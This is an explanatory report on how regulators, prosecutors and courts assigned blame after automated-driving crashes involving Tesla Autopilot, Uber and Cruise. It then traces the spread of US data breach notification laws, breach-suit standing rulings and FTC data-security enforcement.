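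Eight months later, the NTSB published its own findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. But it added that Autopilot's design had "permitted his prolonged disengagement" from driving.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times, followed by a chime six of those times, but a brief touch of the wheel was enough to clear the warning. At one point it went almost six minutes without detecting his hands. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entrance and exit ramps, but the software let Brown use it on a road with driveways and cross traffic.

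Both agencies accepted that Autopilot had worked as designed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said so but added that it "gave far too much leeway to the driver," BloombergNEF reported. The agencies reached different conclusions partly because NHTSA was deciding whether to seek a recall, while the NTSB was looking for ways to prevent future crashes.

The law did not require NHTSA to reach this conclusion, though. The agency acknowledged in its report that reasonably foreseeable misuse may amount to a defect, and that manufacturers have to "design with the inattentive driver in mind." NHTSA thought Tesla's warnings dealt with that risk, but the NTSB found them ineffective because a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking.

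One of NHTSA's statistics was also weak. The agency reported that crashes per mile that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed automatic steering. This compared all driving before and after installation, so it did not show the crash rate while the feature was in use. In 2019 the consulting firm Quality Control Systems obtained the data and reported that mileage figures were incomplete for most of the cars. Among cars with complete figures, the crash rate had gone up.

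NHTSA had recently been stricter with comma.ai, a startup that planned to sell a driver-assistance kit. Robohub's *NHTSA ODI report exonerates Tesla in fatal crash* (2017) notes that the agency told the company it was not enough to say the driver remained responsible, since some drivers would probably misuse the product. Mobileye, which supplied Autopilot's camera system, said it had warned Tesla not to allow hands-free driving. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate. The Associated Press' *US ends probe of Tesla fatal crash without seeking recall* (2017) reports that NHTSA considered Mobileye's statements and still found no defect.

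Tesla had changed the software in September 2016, while both investigations were open. A driver who needed three sets of warnings now lost automatic steering for an hour or until restarting the car. At highway speeds, the first warning could still take two or three minutes to appear. A United Nations regulation about to take effect in Europe required a warning after 15 seconds.

NHTSA had written that closing the case did not mean there was no defect, and in 2021 it opened a new investigation. This time it concluded that Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes," at least 13 of them fatal. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls. NHTSA's first decision had stood for almost seven years, although the agency could have revised it sooner.

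### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching in the right lane at 44 miles per hour with its automated system on and Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of Herzberg | System's prediction or action |
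|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detects her about 350 feet ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Alternates between predicting that she will stay still and that she will travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicts that she will stay still, then that she will travel along the next lane |
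| 1.5 | Unknown object | Finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and starts a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, when it was traveling at 39 miles per hour, and braked after the collision.

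The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company knew that people crossed outside crosswalks because its operators routinely encountered them, and it used motorized dummies to train operators to watch for them.

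Even after the system detected the emergency, Uber's settings kept it from braking hard. Engineers had added a one-second delay before braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The settings also limited braking to 7 meters per second squared and allowed it to increase by only 5 meters per second squared each second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, more than the 1.2 seconds left before impact. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not use it to reduce the force of the impact.

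Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### The causes the NTSB identified

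The NTSB divided responsibility for the crash among four parties:

- Vasquez did not watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB called this the probable cause.
- Uber assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The NTSB traced these contributing causes to a poor safety culture.
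- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.
- Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk.

The evidence against Vasquez was strong. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times.

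Uber could have noticed what its operator was doing, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But supervisors rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber made few checks in the eleven months to February 2018, yet caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).

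Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, so Uber had never filed one. The city also played a small part. The median where Herzberg began crossing had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, next to signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk. After her death, Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Even so, it ranked the operator first and the company second among the causes, which resembles how prosecutors treated them.

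### Enforcement choices in Tempe

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The suspension did not change the rules, and in late 2019 other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms. A quick settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but this one meant that no court decided in their case whether a company is liable when its unfinished software fails to brake and its employee doesn't notice.

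The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the criminal case to neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no detailed reasons, and the NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months later. One likely obstacle was proving that any one person had the mens rea, or state of mind, that a homicide charge requires, because the decisions that made the car dangerous were spread among many people.

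Polk sent the question of Vasquez's liability back to the original office. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she took a plea bargain, no jury heard her defense, which would have included evidence about Uber.

The best-known death involving an automated car therefore left later courts with no ruling on whether the company was responsible. Its influence had to come from the NTSB's report and from what people inferred about whom prosecutors would charge.

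### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had described this pattern before Herzberg died. She called it a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the technology and its maker. Elish developed the idea from earlier disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems.

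The idea fits the Tempe prosecution well. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although others had removed the second operator, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and programmed the one-second delay.

It is less convincing about how much control Vasquez had. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided or softened the collision. Uber prohibited phone use, and its training covered pedestrians crossing mid-block. By both her own account and her lawyers', Vasquez was not watching the road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and had looked down to check work messages on another phone.

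Uber, however, controlled the conditions that made such a lapse likely. The research the NTSB reviewed consistently shows that people are poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. A company that relies on one person's attention in those circumstances should expect it to lapse sometimes, and Uber already had evidence of this because it had caught 18 operators with phones.

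Vasquez deserved some of the blame, and the idea of a moral crumple zone explains what happened to Uber's share better than it explains hers. Brown's case is similar. He ignored Tesla's instructions, but Tesla's software made them easy to ignore, and for several years the regulator treated the instructions as adequate.

### What companies changed in their testing

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then, according to the NTSB, Uber had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and programmed the system to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It gave investigators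 records showing that it now carried out the drug tests its policy had always required.

The evidence that the new software worked better came mainly from Uber. The company reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, though it was testing at much lower speeds than before. In its simulation of the crash, the revised system started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision.

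Uber's most ambitious commitment, to build a formal system for managing safety risks throughout its self-driving unit, was still a plan when the NTSB reported. The company expected to finish the system in 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to a competitor, Aurora.

There is less evidence about other companies. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests on public roads after the crash. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the testing guidance they issued in July 2018. The guidance asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. It was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for permits, and all were using two operators by late 2019. Some had already used two operators before the crash, so the crash does not fully explain the practice.

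Companies were less willing to publish how they managed safety. NHTSA had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but by late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not evaluate them. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make the reports mandatory and judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough.

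### Whether blaming the human became the norm

Drivers have continued to get most of the blame in crashes involving driver assistance, where there is always a human driver. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation. In 2023 two California juries sided with Tesla against plaintiffs who blamed Autopilot for crashes.

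*Benavides v. Tesla* departed from this pattern. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

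The jury still assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, McGee. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a similar NTSB finding about a driver whose Tesla hit a family's home in Texas. That driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Miami verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable despite such a finding, at least if jurors think its design encouraged the driver to stop paying attention.

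In July 2026, with Tesla's appeal pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by news site Electrek. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the cap applies to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $130 million. If it applies to the total compensation before the jury divided responsibility, the limit would be about $390 million and the award would not be reduced. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it.

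Other recent disputes have done less to clarify the law on deaths. Tesla settled a suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported. A federal appeals court undid a class action that accused the company of misleading buyers about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

Regulators have meanwhile put more duties on companies. In its report on Brown's death, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and the miles driven with automation on. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, usually within a day. The order did not require mileage, so the reports cannot show crash rates per mile. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days and ended the requirement to report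 some less serious driver-assistance crashes.

The reporting order gave NHTSA a way to penalize Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500. All three penalties were for failing to disclose what had happened, and no regulator fined Cruise for how its car drove. Cruise lost far more when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

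Traffic law was also harder to enforce against cars with nobody inside, because police had no driver to ticket. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, officers can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in moving responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for the driving of each self-driving system the government authorizes. While the system is on, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offenses such as dangerous driving. Companies and their managers can be prosecuted for withholding safety information or giving false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

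The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't in the time allowed. British regulators and courts will still have to decide how quickly someone who has stopped watching the road can fairly be expected to start driving again.

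## Requiring disclosure before compensation: the first data breach laws, suits and settlements

Legislators mostly responded to the first widely noticed data breaches by requiring organizations to tell people that someone might have taken their information. They left courts to decide whether anyone owed those people money. This largely postponed the argument over blame that officials had to have after the crashes in Florida and Arizona.

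### The California payroll breach

On April 5, 2002, an intruder broke into a server at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which held payroll records for California's 265,000 state employees. The records included Social Security numbers, which a thief can use to borrow money in someone else's name. Staff discovered the intrusion a month later, during routine maintenance, and the state took another two weeks to tell its employees. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) reports that the server sat outside the center's firewall and lacked a software patch that would have stopped the attack. The center's director doubted that anyone would ever be completely sure the data was safe.

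That September California passed the first state law requiring organizations to disclose such breaches. The law, usually called SB 1386, took effect in July 2003 and applied to state agencies and anyone doing business in California. They had to notify residents if an unauthorized person had acquired, or probably acquired, their unencrypted personal information. Personal information meant a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identification number, or a financial account number and its access code. Organizations had to send the notice without unreasonable delay, unless doing so would interfere with a police investigation. Residents could sue over harm from a failure to notify them, but the law did not entitle them to payment for the exposure itself or set a standard for how well organizations had to protect their data.

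Skinner saw California's law as a change of direction because it put a duty on the organizations that hackers broke into. Legislators had previously concentrated on punishing hackers, as Congress did after the Morris worm.

The idea of requiring notice predated the payroll breach. Joseph Simitian, one of the law's two main authors, told its history in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). In February 2002 he was a first-term member of the State Assembly, preparing a modest bill on websites' privacy policies. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. One of them, Deirdre Mulligan, suggested a duty to notify people of breaches, which Simitian had already considered and dropped as too ambitious. The other lawyer thought it would at least give him something to trade away.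 The bill passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the bare minimum.

Then all 120 state legislators received the letter about the payroll breach, because they were state employees too. Steve Peace, a senior senator who led the Senate's privacy committee, wanted a notification law of his own. He and Simitian agreed to put the notice requirement into two identical bills, one of them Peace's SB 1386. At the end of August, the Assembly gave final approval to Simitian's version unanimously and without debate.

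### How far the theory of focusing events fits

A *focusing event* is a visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard definition, which the political scientist Thomas Birkland gave in 1997. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, do harm or suggest future harm, affect a definable place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

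The payroll breach fits most of this definition. It affected a definable group that included legislators, who learned about it from the same form letter as everyone else in the group. Only the news of the breach was sudden, since the intrusion had gone unnoticed for a month.

John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", also counted a policymaker's personal experience as a kind of focusing event. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that personal experience is a different phenomenon and should be left out, because it does not happen at one identifiable time and place. In California the two are hard to separate. The breach happened on a known date, but Simitian thought it was "of immeasurable help" that every legislator had been a victim and had heard about it late.

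Birkland now also regards his original theory as too mechanical. He argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create policies by themselves. This fits California well, since the breach won votes for a requirement that was already in a bill. The breach was also not the only reason for those votes. Simitian and Peace had accepted several of industry's requests, including the exemption for encrypted data, a narrower definition of personal information and cheaper forms of notice for very large breaches. Some Republicans welcomed a chance to criticize the state bureaucracy. The 41 votes for the earlier bill are also a poor measure of support for notice, because that bill regulated privacy policies too.

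### ChoicePoint and the spread to fifty states

The law received little national attention until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal information, wrote to about 35,000 Californians. Con artists posing as legitimate businesses had opened around 50 accounts with the company and obtained people's records. ChoicePoint had known about the fraud since the previous fall. It said investigators had asked it to delay telling consumers, according to Claims Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005).

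ChoicePoint at first resisted notifying people outside California, CBS News' *Data Theft Warning Widens* reported. A spokesman said the company had no evidence that the problem extended beyond the state. Attorneys general from 38 states demanded the same warning for their residents, according to Associated Press' *Calls for federal regulation grow with data retailer scandal*, and ChoicePoint sent 110,000 more letters. The company reached the resulting total of 145,000 by counting only records taken after July 1, 2003, the day California's law took effect, according to ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*.

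ChoicePoint fits the definition of a focusing event better than the payroll breach does, at least for the country as a whole. But the public learned of it only because California required the letters. A disclosure law can therefore reveal breaches that lead other legislatures to pass similar laws. LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank soon reported breaches too. By the end of October 2005, a consumer group had counted 80 breaches in eight months, affecting more than 50 million people. DeLeo and colleagues note that legislatures tend to act after several events have accumulated, so these later disclosures may have mattered as much as ChoicePoint's.

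Within days of the news, a Georgia legislator proposed a bill modeled on California's. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) reported that 26 states were considering notification bills by that April. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy advocate, said that other states "were a bit jealous" and wanted to do at least as well. Forty-four states had notification laws by June 2009. Alabama was the last state to pass one, in 2018, after a breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the records of nearly 148 million people, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018).

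Congress considered almost twenty bills in the two years after the ChoicePoint news but passed no general law. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, attributes this partly to overlapping committees and partly to a dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws. Companies wanted one national rule to replace many different ones, while consumer advocates feared it would be weaker than the best state laws.

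Regan also gives the clearest evidence that California influenced what others considered by going first. Its law focused Congress on notification as the proper response to a breach, because a working example already existed. Hoofnagle thought a credit freeze, which lets people stop lenders from seeing their credit reports, was "much more important than notice" because it prevents a thief from opening accounts. The focus on notification did not stop states from pursuing freezes. Nineteen were considering freeze laws in the same year, and several states already had them.

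### What states copied and what they changed

Most states kept the core of California's law. They typically defined a breach in California's words, as an "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data," and required organizations to write to the people affected. Which state's law applies depends on where the affected person lives, not where the company is. A store in Oregon that loses a Californian's data has to follow California's law, so one state's law can influence companies throughout the country.

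The details varied much more.

| Feature | California's 2002 law | Examples of later changes |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | An unauthorized person acquires the data | Some states require notice only if harm is reasonably likely |
| Deadline | No unreasonable delay | 30 days in Colorado and Florida; 45 in Alabama, Arizona and Oregon; 60 in Louisiana and South Dakota |
| Notice to the state | None | Attorney general told if a breach affects more than 250 people in South Dakota or 1,000 in Alabama |
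| Contents of the letter | Unspecified | Nearly a dozen states set requirements by 2009 |
| Security of the data | No requirement | Alabama requires reasonable security measures |

*State Data Breach Notification Laws 2018 in Review* (2019) and Pew Charitable Trusts give the deadlines, and Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws* gives the thresholds. ZwillGen describes the security requirement in Alabama, the last state to pass a breach notification law.

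California later borrowed from the states that had copied its law. By 2009 Simitian wanted notification letters to be clearer and the state to receive a copy, and he cited other states' laws as a guide. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed three versions of his bill before Governor Jerry Brown signed one in 2011. In 2026 California also began requiring notice within 30 days, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

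The duty to notify has thus lasted, though legislatures have kept revising its terms. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because states could change the law fairly easily and often did. The stronger evidence is that almost every state began by requiring notification, when it could have required better security or payments to victims.

### Whether notification reduced identity theft

States adopted disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without one. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average.

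An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues explains the design. They obtained the number of identity theft complaints that people in each state made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and divided the period into half-years. Fifty states and 16 half-years gave 800 observations. Only California had a law in force before 2005. Laws took effect in 8 states that year, 19 in 2006 and another 17 by the end of 2009. The main equation was, in simplified form:

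log(complaints) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error

The variable "law" is 1 if the state had a notification law in that half-year and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's persistently high rate of identity theft, and the period effect accounts for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment, population, other fraud complaints and credit freeze laws. β therefore measures how complaints changed in states that adopted a law compared with states that had not yet done so. In the draft, β was −0.057, which the researchers report as a 5.7% reduction in complaints, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

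This comparison would be misleading if states passed laws in response to rising identity theft. The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Legislative calendars, committee votes and chance seem to have mattered more, as in Simitian's account. A law might also make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide part of a real reduction. The result held when the researchers adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft.

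The result still calls for caution. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, using data through 2007, found a reduction of only 2%. The equation also measures all identity theft, although breaches cause only part of it. If breaches caused 35%, the highest share the researchers cite, and the laws affected no other identity theft, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean that the laws prevented about one in six breach-related thefts. That would be a large effect for letters that many people ignore. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending such letters, but the study did not measure this.

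Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws, and no decrease in misuse of the data over the longer term. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided counting breaches because a notification law reveals breaches that would otherwise stay hidden, so the count can rise even when the actual number does not.

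*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) helps explain the mixed results by estimating the effects of separate provisions. It compares states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not. The basic duty to notify reduced identity theft reports by roughly 3% to 5%. Requiring notice to state regulators reduced them by about 10%, as did covering encrypted data. Requiring notice even of low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%, though this could be partly because worried people made more reports.

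If Kesari is right, the part of California's law that every state copied did less good than some of the changes states made later. Regulators can investigate a company and compare many breaches, but someone who receives a breach notice can only try to protect themselves.

### The first rulings on whether exposure is an injury

People who received notification letters also learned that they might have a reason to sue. To win money in federal court, they first had to establish *standing*, which the Constitution requires, by showing a concrete injury that had already happened or was imminent. They also had to show that the law they sued under, usually state law, allowed compensation for their kind of loss. A court could find that they had standing and still rule that they were owed nothing.

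This happened in *Pisciotta v. Old National Bancorp* (2007). An intruder had broken into a website where people applied to an Indiana bank for accounts and loans. The plaintiffs had not lost money or suffered identity theft, but they wanted the bank to pay for credit monitoring, a service that alerts customers to new activity on their credit reports. The Seventh Circuit held that an increased risk of future harm was enough for standing. It then ruled for the bank because it did not think Indiana law would require a company to pay for monitoring when nobody had misused the data.

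The court relied partly on Indiana's new notification law, which required companies to disclose breaches. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, and it had no provision for compensating the people affected. The judges inferred that legislators would have included one if they had wanted companies to pay, so they used a law meant to help victims of breaches as a reason not to compensate them. The court also had other reasons, since negligence law generally requires a present injury and courts elsewhere had rejected similar claims. But the ruling shows how the first official response to a new harm can influence the next one, even when the two deal with different questions.

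*Krottner v. Starbucks* (2010) arose after a thief stole a laptop containing the unencrypted names, addresses and Social Security numbers of about 97,000 Starbucks employees. Someone tried to open a bank account with one employee's number, but the bank closed it before the employee lost anything. The Ninth Circuit held that the employees had standing to sue because they faced a credible threat of real and immediate harm. In a separate decision, it held that they had not shown a loss that Washington's negligence law would compensate.

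Unlike the two earlier courts, the Third Circuit held in *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011) that the plaintiffs lacked standing. A hacker had entered the system of a payroll company that held records on about 27,000 people. The court saw no evidence that the hacker had read, copied or understood the data, and said the plaintiffs would be harmed only if a series of guesses proved correct. It also faulted the earlier courts for failing to examine whether the threatened harm was imminent.

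| Case | How the data was exposed | Standing | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pisciotta* | Intrusion into a bank's website | Yes | No, under Indiana law |
| *Krottner* | Theft of an unencrypted laptop | Yes | No, under Washington law |
| *Reilly* | Intrusion into a payroll system | No | Court did not decide |

None of these plaintiffs won money, so the disagreement about standing made less difference at first than it seemed to. *Reilly* is also a counterexample to the cascade model, because the Third Circuit read the earlier courts' reasons and was not persuaded. Its departure was easier to justify than simple disagreement would have been, because the earlier plaintiffs had somewhat better evidence that a criminal wanted their data.

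### Standing after *Clapper* and *TransUnion*

The Supreme Court has influenced these suits mainly through cases that were not about data breaches. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" to give someone standing to sue, though it acknowledged in a footnote that a substantial risk had sometimes been enough. It also held that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that is not imminent. This made it harder for people who had paid for credit monitoring after a breach to sue on the basis of that expense.

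Many trial courts then dismissed breach suits, but appeals courts disagreed. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit allowed a suit against the retailer Neiman Marcus, where hackers had exposed about 350,000 payment cards and thieves had already used 9,200 of them. The judges asked why anyone would steal such data except to misuse it. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit over a laptop missing from a veterans' hospital, because nobody could show that a thief had wanted or used the data on it. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2018 that *Krottner* was still good law.

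*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members, but the company had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them. By five votes to four, the Court held that only those 1,853 had standing to seek damages over the reports. For the rest, it held, the risk that a business would someday see the false label was not a concrete injury. The Court suggested that a risk could support a claim for damages if it caused a separate harm, and told judges to ask whether an alleged injury closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognized.

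That comparison has helped some victims of breaches. In 2022 the Third Circuit distinguished *Reilly* and allowed a suit by a woman whose former employer had lost her data to a ransomware gang. The gang had posted the data on the dark web, a part of the internet where criminals trade stolen information. In 2023 the Second Circuit went further in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan*. It treated the exposure of a person's Social Security number to a stranger as a concrete injury in itself, because it resembled the old tort of publicly disclosing private facts.

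The Seventh Circuit, which in 2007 had been the first to find standing, held in 2023 that people whose driver's license numbers an insurer's website had revealed had not shown a concrete injury. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit held in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* that only the plaintiffs whose license numbers had appeared on the dark web had standing to seek damages.

Courts generally accept that someone has standing if a criminal has used their data or offered it for sale. They still disagree about whether people have standing when they know only that a stranger obtained their data, and the answer may depend on the region, the type of data and the intruder's apparent motive. The earliest ruling did not settle the question for other courts, or permanently for the court that issued it.

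Standing has also become a less reliable predictor of whether victims receive money. Companies often settle once a suit survives an early motion to dismiss, so courts seldom reach a final decision on compensation. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. Since 2020, California has let residents affected by certain breaches caused by poor security seek a fixed sum, originally $100 to $750 each, without proving how much they lost. Those who sue in federal court still need standing. This remedy took effect more than 17 years after California passed its breach notification law.

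### How the FTC built a security standard

The FTC could act without a victim who had standing to sue, because Congress had given it power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Its first data security cases alleged deception. Eli Lilly, for instance, had promised to protect the privacy of people who signed up for reminders to take their medicine, then revealed their email addresses to one another. The FTC could not use this approach against a company that had made no such promise.

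In June 2005 the FTC announced a settlement with BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of discount stores. The FTC's theory was that poor security can be unfair in itself. BJ's had stored card data unencrypted and for longer than it needed to, left it accessible through common default passwords and failed to secure its wireless networks. Thieves used the data to make millions of dollars of fraudulent purchases. A practice is legally unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The theory fit the facts well because shoppers could not inspect the store's network.

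The consent order required BJ's to set up a comprehensive security program and have an outside auditor examine it every two years for 20 years. ChoicePoint accepted nearly the same terms in 2006. It also agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, the FTC's largest until then, and $5 million to consumers. The FTC could seek the penalty because it alleged that ChoicePoint had also broken a law on credit reports. ChoicePoint called itself a victim of organized criminals, but the FTC said the company had approved customers who gave commercial mail drops as business addresses, and had ignored signs of fraud going back to 2001.

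The FTC kept using these terms in later settlements, and it could rely on the 2006 order when it took further action against ChoicePoint over another breach. Solove and Hartzog regard these and other settlements as a kind of common law. Critics object that the reasoning behind the settlements is untested, since a company may sign only because litigation would cost more.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the FTC's authority over data security. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken card data from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that poor security was not an unfair practice and that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. The court rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, and that after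 the second break-in the company had reason to know its security might be inadequate.

The court's reasoning supports only part of Solove and Hartzog's claim. The court thought consent orders were of little use as a guide to the law, because companies admit no liability in them and they mostly set out what the company must do in future. But it found the FTC's complaints more helpful, since they listed the failures that had led the agency to act, and some closely resembled Wyndham's. Wyndham settled later that year, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

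LabMD, a small medical testing company in Atlanta, refused to settle with the FTC. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file on about 9,300 patients to outsiders. A security firm found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD declined, the firm passed the information to the FTC. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because he saw no likely injury to patients. The agency's commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to adopt a reasonable security program.

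In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out that order. The judges assumed that careless security could be unfair, but held that the order was too vague to enforce. It required LabMD to meet a standard of reasonableness without naming any specific thing the company had to do or stop doing, so a court could not tell whether LabMD had violated the order.

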